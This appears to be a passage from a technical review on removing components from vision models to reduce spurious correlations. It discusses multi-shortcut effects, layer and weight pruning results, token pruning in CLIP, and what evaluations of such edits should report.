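Waterbirds was built with one spurious cue, but real photographs often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet's volleyball class, where the cues include both the background and an object that often appears with the ball. To test whether existing methods can handle more than one shortcut, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the type of car is correlated with both the background and a second object. They found that on both UrbanCars and ImageNet,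 reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others.

Something similar can happen without any retraining. In an invented example, an image shows a city car on a city street next to a cow. The car's shape contributes +0.3 to the score for "city car", the street +0.4 and the cow −0.5. The total is +0.2, and the classifier's answer is correct. After someone removes the components that respond to the street, the cow's unchanged −0.5 outweighs the car's +0.3, so the total falls to −0.2 and the answer is wrong.

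Detecting this requires images with all eight combinations of car, background and object. Comparing images that differ only in the object, before and after removing components, shows whether the object now changes the classifier's answer more often. Average accuracy over the two backgrounds would hide the change.

The earlier results for Debiasing Surgeon on digits with two background colours don't show whether removing components causes such a shift from one colour to the other. They compare images where both colours match the digit with images where neither does, but the shift would appear in images where only one matches.

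### Removing whole layers for speed

Engineers also remove components to make a model faster, without targeting a cue. Their results give an idea of how much removal by itself damages a model.

In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed whole layers, or just their attention or MLP blocks. They scored each part by the average cosine similarity between its input and output over 512 unlabelled images. A similarity near 1 means the part hardly changes the direction of the tokens, so they removed the parts with the highest similarity.

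The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. With no retraining, removing eight of the 40 layers of DINOv2-Giant lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.7%. Removing one of the 12 layers of ViT-Base lowered it from 80.3% to 73.2%, and removing four lowered it to 3.3%. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently, and it reached 72.2% with four layers removed. How many layers a network can lose without a large drop in accuracy therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

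In a second experiment, the team trained a new linear classifier on each pruned network for five epochs and tested it on 12 other datasets. Two of them, CrossD (plankton photographed with different instruments) and LCZ42 (satellite images of different regions), have a shift between training and test images. For DINOv2 and another transformer, SwinV2, most pruned versions did better than the full network on these two datasets.

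The apparent improvement in robustness from removing layers didn't hold up well in a third experiment, where the team used validation images to pick the best version of each network and trained the classifier for 20 epochs.

| Network | CrossD, full → pruned | LCZ42, full → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54.3% → 60.4% | 63.8% → 61.2% |
| DINOv3 | 68.6% → 60.9% | 63.3% → 65.3% |
| SwinV2 | 66.8% → 54.2% | 62.1% → 61.7% |
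| ViT-Base | 32.7% → 27.8% | 48.2% → 41.3% |

Accuracy rose in two of the eight cases and fell in the other six, by up to 12.7 points. The validation images come from the same instrument or regions as the training images, so they are poorly suited to identifying which layers matter after the shift.

Removing components can look beneficial when the baseline is undertrained, which probably explains some of the earlier gains. On a set of 300 tissue images, the classifier using the full DINOv2 put every image in one class after five epochs and scored 41.7%, while removing eight MLP blocks raised the score to 85.0%. After 20 epochs, the full network reached 91.7%.

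Viespoli and Nanni's results suggest that removing components hurts rare classes more than common ones, though they don't report worst-group accuracy. On the six datasets with uneven class sizes, they compared accuracy with the macro F1-score, which weights every class equally. The gap between the two grew from 9.2 points in the full networks to 12.3 after eight removals.

### Some classes lose far more than others

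Removing components can also severely reduce accuracy on a single class without this being visible in the average. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) zeroed 70% of the weights in DeiT-III, a vision transformer, without retraining it. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%.

To find out why, Zhang first looked for each class's circuit in the intact network. A circuit is a small set of units that still reproduces the network's decisions about the class when every other unit is set to its average value. The circuits contained about 15% of the units on average. Zhang then restored some of the deleted weights, either from the class's own circuit or from elsewhere.

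Restoring the weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random units undid at most 42%. A stricter control used weights from outside the circuit that matched it in number, layer and pruning score. Restoring these undid 8% of the damage, compared with 94% for the class's own circuit.

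This is strong evidence that pruning harms a class by removing specific weights the model uses to recognize it. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy in models that Zhang pruned to 90% and then retrained, although circuit size explains only part of the variation (rank correlation of about 0.4).

Zhang removed individual weights throughout the network, a far more drastic change than switching off a few heads, and chose them without regard to any spurious cue. But switching off a head that responds to water could also make the model worse at recognizing alligators, and a test on two kinds of bird would not detect that loss.

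Pruning also makes models less able to tolerate later edits. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the units with their averages, the intact model kept 76% of its accuracy. The models with 70% of their weights removed kept 50% to 55%, even after retraining, and those with 90% removed kept 1% to 2%. Removing the same heads could therefore do much more harm in a pruned model than in an intact one.

### Removing parts of the image instead

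Token pruning is another way to make a vision transformer faster. It discards some of the image patches, so later layers process fewer tokens. Tokens are parts of the input, not components of the model, so the model keeps every head and weight and may discard different patches from the next image.

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested how keeping only 128 of CLIP ViT-L/14's 256 patch tokens affects the worst group. They used two methods to choose the tokens. FastV drops those that receive the least attention in an intermediate layer. MARS, as they call the other method, separates the object from the background without labels, blanks out the background and keeps mostly object tokens. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

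| Dataset | All tokens | FastV | Background blanked (MARS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 59.3% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| OxfordPets | 52.6% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Caltech101 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Blanking the background gave the largest gains on the two datasets where the background was planted as a spurious cue, but greatly reduced accuracy on most of the others. It lowered average accuracy over the eight datasets from 79.9% to 48.2%, while FastV lowered it only to 79.7%.

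On UrbanCars, the edit raised accuracy on the worst group by 17.5 points, but the edited model can still barely tell the two types of car apart. Its average accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.6%, and guessing would give 50%. Zawish and Davy also don't report how the edit changed reliance on the background and on the second object separately, so their result doesn't test the problem that Li and colleagues raised.

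Zawish and Davy propose a way to predict whether blanking will help. For each group of images, they compare how well the background patches and the object patches match a general description such as "a photo of a bird":

SIM = average over groups of (background similarity − object similarity)

If SIM is positive, the background matches the description better than the object does, and blanking is expected to help. The sign of SIM gave the right direction for seven of the eight datasets (p = 0.035), including ImageNet-D, where accuracy was zero before and after blanking. Without ImageNet-D, it was right for six of seven (p = 0.063). The exception was MetaShifts, where the prediction was wrong for all six CLIP models tested.

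The measure has a more basic problem. On datasets where the team expected a background cue, it treated the part of the image that matched the description less well as the object, and it reversed this rule for datasets such as CelebA. The choice of rule largely determines the sign of SIM in advance, so the prediction may come from the team's knowledge of each dataset rather than from anything it measured in CLIP.

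### What a report of a gain should show

A claim that removing components reduced a spurious correlation should come with every group's accuracy before and after removal, and the number of images in each group. Worst-group accuracy is not enough evidence on its own, because it can rise when the decision threshold moves or when the favoured groups get worse and the errors even out.

The report should also give accuracy on ordinary data, where the spurious cue is as common as it will be in use. A non-significant test is not enough to show that accuracy was not lost. After removing 12 layers from DINOv2, Viespoli and Nanni found no significant change over their 12 datasets (p = 1.000), but the 90% confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.4. They had decided beforehand to treat a difference of up to 2 points as negligible, and the interval included larger losses, so they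 counted the result as inconclusive.

An evaluation should measure at least one other cue in the same way as the target cue. For a background edit, that could be an object that often appears beside the animal. The two cues must vary independently in the test images, or a change in one will be mistaken for a change in the other.

Testing the model on an unrelated task is most informative if the task needs the removed information. Someone who removes location heads should test whether the model can still recognise places, since accuracy on close-up photographs of food would reveal little. Measuring accuracy for each class on a broad dataset such as ImageNet would catch losses like the one for alligators.

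The report should compare the chosen components with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and give the spread over many draws as well as the average. Edits that also amplify or retrain something need a separate run with removal alone. When a whole layer is removed, there is no other layer at the same depth to use as a control, so the comparison can instead remove other layers, as Viespoli and Nanni did in three random draws per setting. Choosing layers by similarity clearly beat random removal on SwinV2 and ViT-Base, but not on DINOv2, where almost any moderate selection of layers did about equally well.
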